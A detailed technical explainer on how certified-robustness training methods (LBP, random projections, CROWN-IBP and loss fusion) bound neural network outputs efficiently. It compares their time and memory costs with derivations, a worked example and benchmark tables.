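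Shi and colleagues compared the three approaches on classifiers of restaurant reviews (Yelp) and film reviews (SST), with one perturbed word per sentence. They reduced the hidden layers to a quarter of their usual width so that the purely backward version could run. The table gives results for perturbations measured in the $\ell_2$ norm. The radius is the average perturbation size that each method could prove harmless, so larger is better.

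| Method | Yelp time | Yelp radius | SST time | SST radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 12.4 s | 0.599 | 12.6 s | 0.366 |
| Backward only | 140.4 s | 0.947 | 178.8 s | 0.439 |
| Combined | 26.0 s | 0.946 | 24.3 s | 0.439 |

The combined method gave almost exactly the same radius as backward passes alone and took between a fifth and a seventh of the time. Using only forward passes was twice as fast as the combined method, but the radius was 37% smaller on Yelp and 17% smaller on SST. This is about the best case for stored linear functions, because only one word could change. If every pixel of an image may change, there is no small set of perturbed inputs to exploit.

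### Stopping the backward pass early

Lyu and colleagues applied a similar shortcut to image classifiers in *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*. Their method, Relaxed-CROWN, bounds layer $k$ as follows.

1. Start a backward pass at layer $k$ and substitute back through $v$ layers, as CROWN does.
2. At layer $k-v$, replace each neuron with a stored linear function of the input. For a lower bound, use the stored lower function where the coefficient is positive and the upper function where it is negative.
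3. Concretize the result to get the intermediate bounds of layer $k$.
4. Store the new linear functions so that later layers can use them.

With $v=1$, the pass goes back only one layer before it reaches a stored function, which amounts to forward mode. Lyu and colleagues call this version linear bound propagation, or LBP. That term usually means the whole family of methods, but LBP here refers only to their version. If $v$ is large enough for every pass to reach the input, the method becomes full CROWN.

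The small network from the worked example, whose output is $-2a_3+a_4$, shows the effect of $v$. With $v=1$, the method has to insert separate linear functions for $a_3$ and $a_4$, and the lower limit is $-56$, the same as in forward mode. With $v=2$, the pass first combines the two neurons into $-1.5a_1+2.75a_2-31.5$ and then inserts the stored functions. This order preserves the cancellation between the two neurons and gives a lower limit of $-42$, the same as the full backward pass.

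For wide convolutional layers, only $v=1$ avoids the large matrices, because a program can then apply the convolution directly to the stored functions. With $v=2$, it already has to carry coefficients from one hidden layer to another, which take the 17.2 GB or 41 TB given above when stored densely.

LBP is guaranteed to do no worse than IBP if every unstable neuron gets a lower line of slope 0. The worst case of each neuron's stored functions then gives limits at least as tight as IBP's. At the next layer, LBP adds up these functions before taking the worst case, whereas IBP takes each neuron's worst case first and then adds. LBP's result is never looser, because the same input must be used for all the neurons. The same argument applies to each later layer, up to the output.

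### Does LBP grow linearly?

Lyu and colleagues give the time of LBP as $O(m)$, compared with $O(m^2)$ for full CROWN. Both expressions treat the width and input dimension as fixed. For peak memory, they give

$$d\cdot\max_k n_k$$

for LBP, in place of the product of two layer widths for CROWN.

The $O(m)$ claim is right about depth, because LBP handles each layer once, whereas CROWN returns to the input from every layer. But $O(m)$ omits a factor of the input dimension $d$ in the work per layer. In a fully connected network with layers of width $n$, each layer takes about $n^2d$ multiplications, so $m$ layers take about $mn^2d$, or $O(dr)$.

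LBP's memory is linear in width only while $d$ stays fixed. Adding channels to a CIFAR-10 network leaves the image at 3,072 numbers, so doubling the channels doubles LBP's memory and quadruples CROWN's. If the image grows instead, $d$ and the layer widths grow together. The matrix that LBP stores for the second layer ("second layer to input" in the table) then grows from 0.8 GB to 12.9 GB when the image's side doubles from 32 to 64, and reaches 1.9 TB at 224. CROWN's largest matrix is about 21 times larger at every image size, because the layer has 64 channels and the image has 3.

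Part of that advantage disappears in practice. CROWN can compute its lower bounds first and its upper bounds afterwards, but LBP needs the lower and upper functions at once, because a negative weight turns an upper function into part of a lower one. For a 224 by 224 image, the two matrices take 3.9 TB. If the program also keeps the previous layer's functions until the new ones are complete, it holds four matrices. For a CIFAR-10 image, four matrices take 3.2 GB, which fits in the 12 GB that full CROWN exceeded. But each image in a batch needs its own set, so training on batches of 100 would take over 300 GB for these two layers alone.

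Lyu and colleagues report 0.006 seconds for IBP, 0.027 for LBP and 0.25 for CROWN, which makes LBP about nine times as fast as CROWN and 4.5 times as slow as IBP. The network was small enough for full CROWN to run, so these timings are weak evidence of how running time grows. Even for an image of a handwritten digit, which has 784 inputs, $O(dr)$ would make LBP hundreds of times slower than IBP, which needs only about two ordinary passes. The measured gap is much smaller, probably because a GPU can process many columns at once, though this stops helping once the columns fill the GPU.

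LBP gave lower verified errors than IBP on networks that were too large for full CROWN. It therefore recovers some of the tightness that intervals lose, and its memory and time requirements are manageable for CIFAR-10 images. For Tiny-ImageNet, whose colour images are 64 by 64 pixels, the verified errors in the main text of the paper come from IBP alone. One plausible reason is memory. By the memory formula, LBP's lower and upper functions would take 26 GB for a single image with two layers of 64 channels at full resolution.

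## How does CROWN-IBP avoid bounding every hidden neuron backward?

CROWN-IBP computes its intermediate bounds with interval arithmetic and runs only one backward pass, starting from the margins, so it carries back $K$ rows instead of $N$. Before CROWN-IBP appeared in 2019, researchers had tried to make linear bounds practical for training by estimating them from random samples.

### Random projections

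Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*, trained networks on linear bounds very similar to CROWN's. The difference lies in the lower line of an unstable neuron, which has the same slope as the upper line, $\frac{u}{u-l}$. Because the two lines are parallel, the slope doesn't depend on the sign of a coefficient. The coefficients that express layer $k$ in terms of the input are then a fixed product,

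$$A=W_kD_{k-1}W_{k-1}\cdots D_1W_1,$$

where each diagonal matrix $D$ holds the slopes of one layer. CROWN has no such product, because its slopes differ from row to row.

Bounding a neuron requires two sums of absolute values. One is the dual norm $\|a\|_1$ of the neuron's row, used for concretization. The other comes from the intercepts of the upper lines, which contribute to a lower bound only where a coefficient $a_j$ is negative. Since $\max(0,-a_j)=\tfrac12(|a_j|-a_j)$, this contribution is a weighted sum of absolute values plus a linear term that takes only one extra vector. Computing both sums exactly requires sending one vector through the network for each input coordinate and another for each unstable neuron. Wong and Kolter considered this infeasible for ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes, and suggested random projections as one alternative.

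Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018) put the suggestion into practice in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*. Their estimate relies on a property of the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped distribution with very heavy tails. If $R_1,\dots,R_d$ are independent standard Cauchy numbers, the weighted sum $a_1R_1+\dots+a_dR_d$ is also Cauchy, and its scale is exactly $\|a\|_1=|a_1|+\dots+|a_d|$. This scale is also the median of the sum's absolute value, so a program can estimate $\|a\|_1$ by drawing several such sums and taking the median of their absolute values, without computing the individual coefficients. The average would not work, because a Cauchy variable has no finite mean.

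The method works forward through the network:

1. Fill $s$ vectors of the size of the input with Cauchy numbers.
2. Multiply them by the first weight matrix. Each neuron now holds $s$ numbers, and the median of their absolute values estimates the norm of its row.
3. Use the estimates to compute $l$ and $u$ for the layer, and from these the slopes.
4. Start another $s$ random vectors at this layer for the intercepts of its unstable neurons.
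5. Multiply all the vectors by the slopes and the next weight matrix, and repeat.

Wong and colleagues used $s=50$ in most experiments, regardless of network size. They say their method scales linearly with the number of hidden units, while the exact method scales quadratically. This description fits networks in which each neuron has a fixed number of connections, but not fully connected ones.

They tested the growth by adding filters to a single convolutional layer with inputs the size of images from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. On one Titan X GPU, the exact method ran out of memory at a little over 50,000 hidden units, while the random estimate handled 4.2 million units in 0.96 seconds.

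Computation scales less well with depth, because every layer starts new vectors that must pass through all the later layers. The largest MNIST network that Wong and colleagues trained, a residual network, had 17 times as many hidden units as their smallest but took 29 times as long per epoch (2,174 seconds instead of 74 for one pass through the training images). The extra layers probably explain much of the difference.

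### What the random estimate cannot guarantee

The estimates are quite noisy. Li, Hastie and Church show in *Nonlinear Estimators and Tail Bounds for Dimension Reduction in $l_1$* that the standard deviation of the median is about $\frac{\pi}{2\sqrt s}$ of the true norm when the number of projections $s$ is large, or 22% for 50 projections. With 20 or fewer, the estimate is also much too high on average, but this bias is negligible above 50.

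More projections reduce the noise, but about half of the estimates still fall below the true norm. An underestimated norm makes the interval too narrow, so the neuron's real input can fall outside the interval where its bounding lines are valid. The error then passes into every later layer, and the final number is no longer a proven bound.

This is acceptable in training, which needs only a useful signal for adjusting the weights. On Wong and colleagues' small MNIST network, training with 50 projections gave a verified error of 4.99%, compared with 4.48% for exact training. They computed the verified error with exact bounds, which need less memory at test time because the program stores no gradients.

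For networks too large even for that, they propose a bound that holds with high probability. It uses a geometric mean instead of the median because the probability of a large underestimate then has a known limit. On a small MNIST network, the proof for one image depends on 6,572 estimates. For all of them to hold with 99% probability, the program can draw ten independent sets of 200 projections, increase each estimate by 28%, and keep the largest of the ten. This takes 2,000 random vectors, while the exact method needs 784 vectors, one per pixel. A network this small therefore gains little from the probabilistic bound, which is also looser.

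### The CROWN-IBP algorithm

Zhang and colleagues proposed CROWN-IBP in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*. The method has no random step, so the training loss includes a proven bound for every batch.

1. **Interval pass.** Run IBP from input to output, with the margins merged into the last weight matrix. This gives $l$ and $u$ for every hidden neuron and a lower bound $M_{\text{IBP}}$ on each margin.
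2. **Relaxation.** Use $l$ and $u$ to find the unstable neurons and choose their bounding lines.
3. **Backward pass.** Start from the margins and substitute back to the input, as in CROWN. Concretizing gives a second lower bound on each margin, $M_{\text{CROWN-IBP}}$.
4. **Mixing.** Combine the two bounds with a weight $\beta$ between 0 and 1:

$$\underline M=(1-\beta)\,M_{\text{IBP}}+\beta\,M_{\text{CROWN-IBP}}.$$

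A weighted average of two lower bounds is itself a lower bound, so $\underline M$ is valid for any $\beta$. The trainer then minimises

$$\kappa\,L(\text{actual scores})+(1-\kappa)\,L(-\underline M),$$

where $L$ is the cross-entropy loss and $\kappa$ sets how much ordinary accuracy counts against proven robustness.

After a few epochs of ordinary training, the perturbation size $\epsilon$ rises gradually from 0 to its target, while $\beta$ usually falls from 1 to 0. IBP is very loose on a network that has not yet adapted to it, so the tighter bound matters most at the start. Once $\beta$ reaches 0, the trainer can skip the backward bounding pass. On CIFAR-10, this pass ran in 1,600 of 3,200 epochs, except at the smallest perturbation, $\epsilon=2/255$, where Zhang and colleagues kept $\beta$ at 1 to the end.

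### From $O(Nr)$ to $O(Kr)$

The interval pass takes about $2r$ and the backward pass about $(K-1)r$. The backward pass computes only lower bounds, which takes half the work of computing upper bounds too. For ten classes ($K = 10$), the total is about $11r$, regardless of how many hidden neurons the network has.

Memory falls even more sharply. In the CIFAR-10 network with two layers of 65,536 neurons, the largest coefficient matrix shrinks from 17.2 GB to 2.4 MB, because it has nine rows instead of 65,536. Training has to store one such matrix for each step of a backward pass, but CROWN-IBP makes only one pass. For ten layers of 1,000 neurons, storing the matrices takes about 0.4 MB per image with CROWN-IBP and 360 MB with full CROWN.

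CROWN-IBP also handles convolutions more efficiently than full CROWN. Full CROWN must multiply one convolutional layer by another, with a diagonal matrix of slopes in between, and Zhang and colleagues note that GPUs have no efficient operation for this. Existing programs wrote out at least one of the convolutions as a dense matrix or used sparse matrices, both of which run slowly on GPUs. CROWN-IBP starts its backward pass from a small fully connected layer, so it has only a few rows to pass through each convolution. It can do this with a transposed convolution, a standard GPU operation that doesn't require writing out the convolution as a large matrix.

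### How much tightness it gives up

CROWN-IBP's backward pass from the margins to the input still preserves cancellations between neurons, but its relaxations are looser because IBP's intervals are wider.

In the small worked example, this does not loosen the bounds. The backward pass there already used intermediate bounds from IBP, so it was in effect CROWN-IBP. If full CROWN uses the same lower lines of slope 0, it finds the same range for $z_3$, from $-36$ to 28, and the same output limits of $-42$ and 24.3. In deeper networks, the intervals can widen over more layers.

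Zhang and colleagues tracked the average gap between CROWN-IBP's margin bounds and IBP's while training DM-large, their largest convolutional network. CROWN-IBP's bounds were much tighter when $\epsilon$ began to rise, but the gap shrank almost to zero as the network learned weights that make interval bounds tight. Dropping the backward pass late in training therefore loosens the bounds very little.

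On such networks, full CROWN may not be tighter than IBP. For a four-layer MNIST network trained with IBP, the verified error at $\epsilon=0.3$ was 10.68% using IBP bounds and 65.26% using CROWN bounds. The slopes are a likely cause, since the least-area rule also gave a worse bound than intervals in the worked example.

### Measured time and memory

On a small four-layer MNIST network, Zhang and colleagues found that the older random-projection method, with 50 projections, was 8 times slower than CROWN-IBP and used 4 times as much memory.

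The gap in time widens on larger networks. The table gives total training times on RTX 2080 Ti GPUs with 11 GB of memory each. The runs on DM-large used four GPUs and the others used one.

| Dataset and network | IBP | CROWN-IBP | 50 projections |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 convolutions, up to 8 channels | 245 s | 371 s | 1,708 s |
| MNIST, 4 convolutions, up to 32 channels | 364 s | 954 s | 35,518 s |
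| MNIST, 3 convolutions, up to 128 channels | 1,032 s | 3,649 s | 160,794 s |
| MNIST, DM-large | 3,769 s | 5,584 s | not run |
| CIFAR-10, 2 convolutions, up to 16 channels | 734 s | 1,148 s | 2,372 s |
| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutions, up to 64 channels | 1,407 s | 4,137 s | 51,145 s |
| CIFAR-10, DM-large | 40,496 s | 91,288 s | not run |

The 128-channel MNIST network took about an hour to train with CROWN-IBP and nearly two days with random projections, 156 times as long as with IBP. So using a fixed number of projections was not enough to make linear bounds fast to compute.

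CROWN-IBP took 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as IBP, well below the factor of nine one might expect from the row count. Zhang and colleagues say this is because the backward pass runs only while $\epsilon$ is rising and uses the GPU more fully than IBP does.

The main CIFAR-10 experiments used 32 cores of Google's TPUs, processors designed for neural networks, to match the setup of the earlier IBP experiments. The method doesn't require that much hardware. Repeating the best runs on four GPUs changed the verified errors by about half a percentage point or less. The DM-large run in the table took about 25 hours.

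The paper has no table of memory use, but Xu and colleagues measured the same approach in 2020 on four GTX 1080 Ti GPUs. Their figures are for one epoch on CIFAR-10, with 256 images per batch and the backward pass switched on.

| Network | Ordinary training | IBP | CROWN-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer convolutional | 11.9 s, 4.4 GB | 22.2 s, 7.1 GB | 56.1 s, 20.5 GB |
| ResNeXt | 14.8 s, 4.7 GB | 32.4 s, 11.3 GB | 132.7 s, 43.7 GB |
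| WideResNet | 19.4 s, 7.2 GB | 43.7 s, 13.5 GB | out of memory |
| DenseNet | 22.1 s, 6.6 GB | 54.4 s, 16.8 GB | out of memory |

ResNeXt needed about nine times the time and memory of ordinary training, which nearly filled the four GPUs' memory. The seven-layer network needed less than five times the time and memory of ordinary training. Even with ten classes, the $K$ rows ruled out some common architectures at this batch size.

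### Ten classes or a thousand

The factor $K$ becomes prohibitive on datasets with many classes. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes, so each image needs 199 rows instead of the nine needed for CIFAR-10. Its images also have four times as many pixels, which makes each row four times as long in a convolutional layer at full resolution. With 64 channels, the coefficients at one such layer take 209 MB per image, or 21 GB for a batch of 100, compared with 0.24 GB for the same batch size on CIFAR-10. With 1,000 classes at Tiny-ImageNet's image size, a batch of 100 would take 105 GB.

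Xu and colleagues tried CROWN-IBP on Tiny-ImageNet with batches of 100, and all four networks ran out of memory. Ordinary training of the seven-layer network needed only 4.2 GB.

Smaller batches would reduce the memory but not the arithmetic. An ordinary epoch of the seven-layer network on Tiny-ImageNet took 57 seconds. If each row took as long as an ordinary pass, an epoch with 199 rows would take about three hours. On CIFAR-10, the measured time was roughly half of what this rule predicts. The same ratio on Tiny-ImageNet would still mean an hour and a half per epoch, or nearly three weeks for 300 epochs.

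Loss fusion, which Xu and colleagues introduced in the same paper, removes the factor $K$. *CTBENCH* (2024) reports that a CROWN-IBP batch with loss fusion takes four times as much computation as a batch of standard training, while an IBP batch takes twice as much.

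## How does loss fusion remove the dependence on the number of classes?

Training requires only one number per image, an upper bound on the worst-case loss. CROWN-IBP gets it by bounding $K-1$ margins and substituting these bounds into the loss formula. Loss fusion instead treats the loss as the last step of the network and bounds it directly. Because the loss is a single number, the backward pass carries only one row of coefficients, however many classes there are.

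Zhang and colleagues had mentioned that random projections could also speed up CROWN-IBP's backward pass. The projections would only have estimated the margin bounds, whereas loss fusion still gives a proven bound.

### Writing the loss as a sum

Let $f_i$ be the score of class $i$ and $y$ the correct class. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class:

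$$L=-\log\frac{e^{f_y}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K}e^{f_i}}.$$

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{f_y}$ gives

$$L=\log S,\qquad S=\sum_{i=1}^{K}e^{-g_i},\qquad g_i=f_y-f_i.$$

Each $g_i$ is a margin. The correct class has a margin of 0 over itself and contributes 1, so $S$ is 1 plus one exponential for each other class.

The logarithm is an increasing function, so the largest possible loss is the logarithm of the largest possible $S$. Xu and colleagues therefore bound $S$ and then take the logarithm of the bound, which is a single number. This avoids relaxing the logarithm, which would have added error.

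Taking $S$ as the network's output adds two steps after the margins, an exponential for each rival class and a sum. The sum is linear, so it adds no relaxation error. The exponential needs a relaxation, but only its upper line matters, because every exponential has coefficient $+1$ in the sum and the goal is an upper bound on $S$.

### A chord above each exponential

Let $v_i=-g_i$ be the amount by which rival $i$'s score exceeds the correct class's score, and suppose that $v_i$ lies between $l_i$ and $u_i$. The exponential is convex, so the chord between the two ends of the interval stays above it:

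$$e^{v_i}\le e^{l_i}+s_i\,(v_i-l_i),\qquad s_i=\frac{e^{u_i}-e^{l_i}}{u_i-l_i}.$$

The upper line of an unstable ReLU is a chord too, and both are the tightest possible upper lines for the same reason. Adding up the chords gives

$$S\le\sum_{i\ne y}s_i v_i+C,\qquad C=1+\sum_{i\ne y}\left(e^{l_i}-s_i l_i\right).$$

Loss fusion combines all the classes into one weighted sum. The weight $s_i$ is the average slope of the exponential over the interval, so the competing classes with the highest upper bounds dominate the sum.

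The whole calculation for one image goes as follows.

1. **Interval pass.** Run IBP from the input to the margins. This gives limits on every hidden neuron and the interval $[l_i,u_i]$ for every rival.
2. **Relaxation.** Choose the lines for the unstable ReLUs and compute the chords.
3. **Merging.** Put the weights $s_i$ into a row and multiply it by the margin matrix and the last weight matrix. The result is a single row with one coefficient per neuron of the last hidden layer.
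4. **Backward pass.** Carry this row back to the input, as CROWN does for any other output.
5. **Concretization.** Take the worst case over the permitted inputs, add the constants and take the logarithm.

The rest of the training recipe, including the gradual switch to IBP bounds, stays as in CROWN-IBP.

When an interval is wide, $e^v$ can overflow, which happens in 32-bit arithmetic once $v$ passes about 88. A program can avoid this by subtracting the same constant $c$ from every exponent, including the correct class's 0, and adding $c$ back after taking the logarithm. If $c$ is the largest of the upper limits and 0, no exponential exceeds 1. The bound doesn't change, because the shift multiplies every chord by the same factor.

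### From $O(Kr)$ to $O(r)$

In a network with 1,000 classes and a layer of 65,536 neurons, one row of coefficients at that layer takes 262 kB in 32-bit arithmetic. For a batch of 100 images, CROWN-IBP's rows take 26 GB in total, while loss fusion's single row per image takes 26 MB in total.

The saving applies at every layer whose coefficients must be stored during training. For 64 by 64 images and 1,000 classes, loss fusion reduces the 105 GB calculated earlier to 105 MB.

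The interval pass takes about $2r$ and the single row about $r$, so the fused bound takes about $3r$. Without fusion, the bound would take about $11r$ for ten classes, $201r$ for 200 and $1{,}001r$ for 1,000.

Some of the work still grows with the number of classes. The last weight matrix has one row per class, and the program computes one chord per rival. But an ordinary pass also multiplies by that matrix, so this work is already part of $r$, and it is usually small. With 512 neurons in the last hidden layer and 1,000 classes, the last matrix takes about half a million multiplications, compared with 38 million for the convolution between two layers of 65,536 neurons.

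### When the fused bound is at least as tight

Merging the classes can also tighten the bound. Xu and colleagues prove this in their Theorem 3, on the condition that both methods use the same interval $[l_i,u_i]$ for every rival. If $\overline S$ is the fused upper bound on $S$, then

$$\max L\;\le\;\log\overline S\;\le\;\log\Big(1+\sum_{i\ne y}e^{u_i}\Big).$$

The right-hand side is the loss computed from separate margins. (One preprint version of the paper calls the bound on $S$ a lower bound in the theorem. This is a slip: the proof in the same version uses an upper bound, and a lower bound on $S$ could not limit the worst loss.)

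The first inequality holds because $\overline S$ is a valid upper bound on $S$ and the logarithm is increasing.

The two methods replace $e^{v_i}$ with different upper bounds. Bounding the margins separately amounts to using the constant $e^{u_i}$, the exponential's largest value on the interval. Loss fusion uses the chord, which equals this constant at $v_i=u_i$ and is lower everywhere else in the interval. The sum of the chords is therefore at most the sum of the constants. In effect, the older method applies interval arithmetic to the exponentials and their sum, while loss fusion extends the linear bounds to them.

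A complete proof must also show that the backward pass's upper bound on the weighted sum $\sum s_iv_i$ does not exceed $\sum s_iu_i$. This holds if the hidden neurons' intervals come from IBP and every unstable ReLU has a lower line of slope 0, a choice that Xu and colleagues suggest for training with loss fusion. A backward pass with these lines is never looser than interval arithmetic, and one merged row is never looser than separate rows added together. When two margins have coefficients of opposite sign on the same neuron, separate rows need both its upper and its lower line, while the merged row adds the coefficients first and needs only one.

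The least-area rule for the slopes has no such guarantee, and it gave looser bounds than plain intervals in the small network bounded by hand earlier.

With only two classes, there is a single rival and so nothing to cancel. If the intervals are the same, the two methods give the same value, because the chord is largest at $u_i$, where it equals the exponential.

### An example with two opposed margins

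In an example with three classes, the correct class always scores 0 and the rivals score $t$ and $-t$, where $t$ ranges from $-1.5$ to 1.5. The margins are then $-t$ and $t$.

Each margin on its own can fall to $-1.5$. Bounding them separately gives

$$\log\left(1+e^{1.5}+e^{1.5}\right)=\log 9.96=2.30.$$

No input produces this loss, because the two rivals cannot both be ahead by 1.5.

For the fused bound, the chord of $e^v$ over $[-1.5,\,1.5]$ is $2.352+1.420\,v$. One rival has $v=t$ and the other $v=-t$, so the sum of their chords is

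$$(2.352+1.420\,t)+(2.352-1.420\,t)=4.705.$$

The variable $t$ cancels. Adding 1 for the correct class gives 5.705, whose logarithm is 1.74. This is the exact worst-case loss, which occurs at both $t=1.5$ and $t=-1.5$.

### What happens when IBP supplies the intervals

The theorem assumes that both methods use the same intervals, but in practice they use different ones. CROWN-IBP gets its margin limits from a backward pass. Loss fusion needs an interval for each margin before its backward pass can start, and it takes these from IBP. Xu and colleagues note after the proof that the intervals differ, so the fused bound may not be tighter.

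The example above can be extended to show the effect. Let the input $x$ lie between $-1.5$ and 1.5, let two hidden neurons both compute $h_1=h_2=\max(0,\,x+2)$, and let

$$t=1.5\,h_1-0.5\,h_2-2.$$

Both neurons are always active, so $t$ equals $x$. A backward pass adds the coefficients 1.5 and $-0.5$ before concretizing and gets the correct range. IBP treats $h_1$ and $h_2$ as independent numbers between 0.5 and 3.5, so it gets $[-3,3]$.

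Over this wider interval the chord is $10.068+3.339\,v$. The variable $t$ still cancels, but the constants now add up to 20.135, and the loss bound rises to $\log 21.135=3.05$.

| How the loss is bounded | Interval for the chords | Loss bound |
|---|---|---|
| Exact worst case | none | 1.74 |
| Fused, with exact intervals | $[-1.5,\,1.5]$ | 1.74 |
| Separate margins from a backward pass (CROWN-IBP) | none | 2.30 |
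| Fused, with IBP intervals | $[-3,\,3]$ | 3.05 |
| IBP alone | none | 3.72 |

Cancellation between the margins tightens the fused bound, but chords that lie too high loosen it. In this example, the fused bound stays below 2.30 as long as IBP's interval is no more than about 1.45 times too wide. Beyond that, bounding the margins separately is better. The fused bound loosens quickly because the chord's height at the middle of the interval grows exponentially with the interval's width. At $v=0$, where the exponential is 1, the chord's height is 2.35 over $[-1.5,\,1.5]$ and 10.07 over $[-3,3]$.

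Theorem 3 is still useful in practice when IBP supplies the intervals. The right-hand side of the inequality is then the loss from IBP alone, so the fused bound is never looser than IBP's if the lower lines have slope 0. The fused bound is not guaranteed to be as tight as the bound from CROWN-IBP with separate margins.

The method is fast because it uses IBP's margin intervals. Backward passes could give tighter intervals, but they would need one row per rival class, and the computation would again scale as $O(Kr)$.

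Training results suggest that the looser bound matters. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (2021) compares CROWN-IBP with and without fusion on CIFAR-10. At $\epsilon=2/255$, where training kept the linear bounds to the end, the verified error was 60.44% with fusion and 43.61% without it.

At $\epsilon=8/255$, where training switched gradually to IBP, the gap was smaller. Fusion raised the verified error from 68.02% to 76.11% on a seven-layer network, and from 66.93% to 68.8% when batch normalization, which rescales each layer's values to a standard range, was added. Fused training also tended to need more epochs to reach good results. These experiments don't show that the chords alone caused the higher error, since fusion also changes the gradients used in training.

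### Time and memory at a fixed batch size

Xu and colleagues measured fused training on the same four GTX 1080 Ti GPUs (44 GB of memory in total) and with the same batch sizes as CROWN-IBP without fusion. The table gives the time and memory for one epoch that uses the linear bounds.

| Dataset and network | IBP | CROWN-IBP with loss fusion |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, seven-layer convolutional | 22.2 s, 7.1 GB | 33.4 s, 10.3 GB |
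| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 54.4 s, 16.8 GB | 90.8 s, 27.5 GB |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 43.7 s, 13.5 GB | 74.8 s, 22.0 GB |
| CIFAR-10, ResNeXt | 32.4 s, 11.3 GB | 55.8 s, 18.6 GB |
| Tiny-ImageNet, seven-layer convolutional | 112.1 s, 7.1 GB | 163.3 s, 10.6 GB |
| Tiny-ImageNet, DenseNet | 318.8 s, 20.6 GB | 514.0 s, 34.8 GB |
| Tiny-ImageNet, WideResNet | 407.7 s, 24.1 GB | 635.5 s, 39.1 GB |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNeXt | 191.3 s, 7.1 GB | 337.8 s, 11.7 GB |

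Without fusion, six of these eight cases had run out of memory. With fusion, every network fitted.

Fused training took 1.5 to 1.8 times as long as IBP and used 1.5 to 1.7 times as much memory. These ratios were about the same for 10 classes as for 200. For the seven-layer network, for example, the time ratio was 1.50 on CIFAR-10 (10 classes) and 1.46 on Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes). This is good evidence that loss fusion removes the dependence on $K$ in practice as well as in the formula.

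Fused training took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as ordinary training. The WideResNet for Tiny-ImageNet needed 39 of the 44 GB of GPU memory, so a large network can still nearly fill the GPUs even with only one row per image.

### The largest batch that fits

Measuring at a fixed batch size understates the saving, because a method that needs less memory can process more images at once and use more of the GPUs' capacity. Xu and colleagues therefore repeated the measurements with the largest batch each method could fit on the same four GPUs. The batch size is in brackets.

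| Dataset and network | IBP | CROWN-IBP without fusion | CROWN-IBP with fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, seven-layer | 11.2 s (3,000) | 46.5 s (600) | 28.2 s (1,700) |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 37.3 s (800) | 187.5 s (150) | 74.5 s (400) |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 37.7 s (1,000) | 236.7 s (160) | 65.7 s (550) |
| CIFAR-10, ResNeXt | 19.7 s (1,200) | 130.4 s (260) | 43.7 s (700) |
| Tiny-ImageNet, seven-layer | 56.5 s (1,100) | 4,344 s (12) | 98.0 s (600) |
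| Tiny-ImageNet, DenseNet | 223.6 s (240) | out of memory | 474.7 s (120) |
| Tiny-ImageNet, WideResNet | 370.7 s (200) | out of memory | 604.7 s (110) |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNeXt | 59.4 s (900) | 5,581 s (12) | 119.3 s (500) |

On CIFAR-10, loss fusion made training 1.6 to 3.6 times faster. On Tiny-ImageNet, it cut the time per epoch for the seven-layer network from 72 minutes to 98 seconds, a factor of 44, and for ResNeXt by a factor of 47. The speedup for DenseNet and WideResNet could not be measured because, without fusion, even one image per GPU did not fit in memory.

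The training times without fusion are roughly what $O(Kr)$ predicts. An ordinary epoch of the seven-layer network took 22.2 seconds. CROWN-IBP without fusion carried 199 rows per image and took 196 times as long. The close match is partly luck, since ResNeXt without fusion took 259 times as long as it did with ordinary training. The batch of 12 gave each GPU only three images, which probably slowed both networks.

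Xu and colleagues describe the gain in training efficiency as two orders of magnitude, but the measured factors are 44 and 47. The auto_LiRPA library's documentation, *Examples*, gives a more accurate figure of about 50 times faster training and describes fusion as essential for datasets with 200 or 1,000 classes.

Loss fusion makes it practical to train on Tiny-ImageNet with linear bounds. Training requires these bounds throughout the 400 epochs over which $\epsilon$ rises. At the speeds in the table, those epochs would take about 20 days for the seven-layer network without fusion and 11 hours with it.

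### Why IBP is still faster

Both IBP and the fused bound take $O(r)$ time, but this notation ignores constant factors. IBP takes about as long as two ordinary passes and the fused bound about as long as three, so fused training should take at least 1.5 times as long as IBP training. The gradient calculation repeats the same work in reverse, which increases both times by a similar factor and leaves the ratio about the same.

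The measured ratios range from about 1.5 to 1.8. The backward pass also does some work at each ReLU that the multiplication count leaves out. This work involves little arithmetic, but the GPU has to read and write every coefficient to do it.

IBP's advantage grows when each method uses its largest batch. The fused method could fit only just over half as many images as IBP and took 1.6 to 2.5 times as long.

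Later measurements on newer hardware are similar. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* reports times for nine combinations of dataset and network on one RTX 2080 Ti. While $\epsilon$ was rising, a fused epoch took 1.4 to 2.1 times as long as an IBP epoch. For the seven-layer network on CIFAR-10, a fused epoch took 78.5 seconds and an IBP epoch took 54.8 seconds.

The difference over a full run was smaller, because both methods use plain IBP after $\epsilon$ reaches its target. Training the same CIFAR-10 network for 160 epochs took 10,641 seconds with fused CROWN-IBP, 22% more than the 8,748 seconds with IBP. On Tiny-ImageNet, where $\epsilon$ rose for only 10 of 80 epochs, the seven-layer network took 7% longer to train with fused CROWN-IBP than with IBP.

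*Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons* (2021) gives a less favourable figure. On one RTX 3090, a CIFAR-10 epoch took 17.4 seconds with IBP, 43.3 with fused CROWN-IBP and 112.4 with CROWN-IBP without fusion. The fused version took 2.5 times as long as IBP, though differences between the programs may account for part of this gap. Even with only ten classes, fusion made CROWN-IBP 2.6 times faster.

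### Training with 1,000 classes

Loss fusion allowed Xu and colleagues to train a WideResNet on a reduced version of ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and images of 64 by 64 pixels. They trained it for 240 epochs, increasing $\epsilon$ during 80 of them, in batches of 110 images. According to them, no one had used linear bounds to train on so many classes before.

Training with loss fusion still took a long time. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) compares it with training SortNet, a type of network whose outputs can never change by more than the largest change to any pixel, so most of the network needs no bound propagation. The larger of two SortNet models took four days to train on two GPUs, seven times faster than the largest fused model of Xu and colleagues. By that ratio, the fused model would need about four weeks on the same GPUs. The smaller SortNet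 model trained 22 times faster than the fused model.

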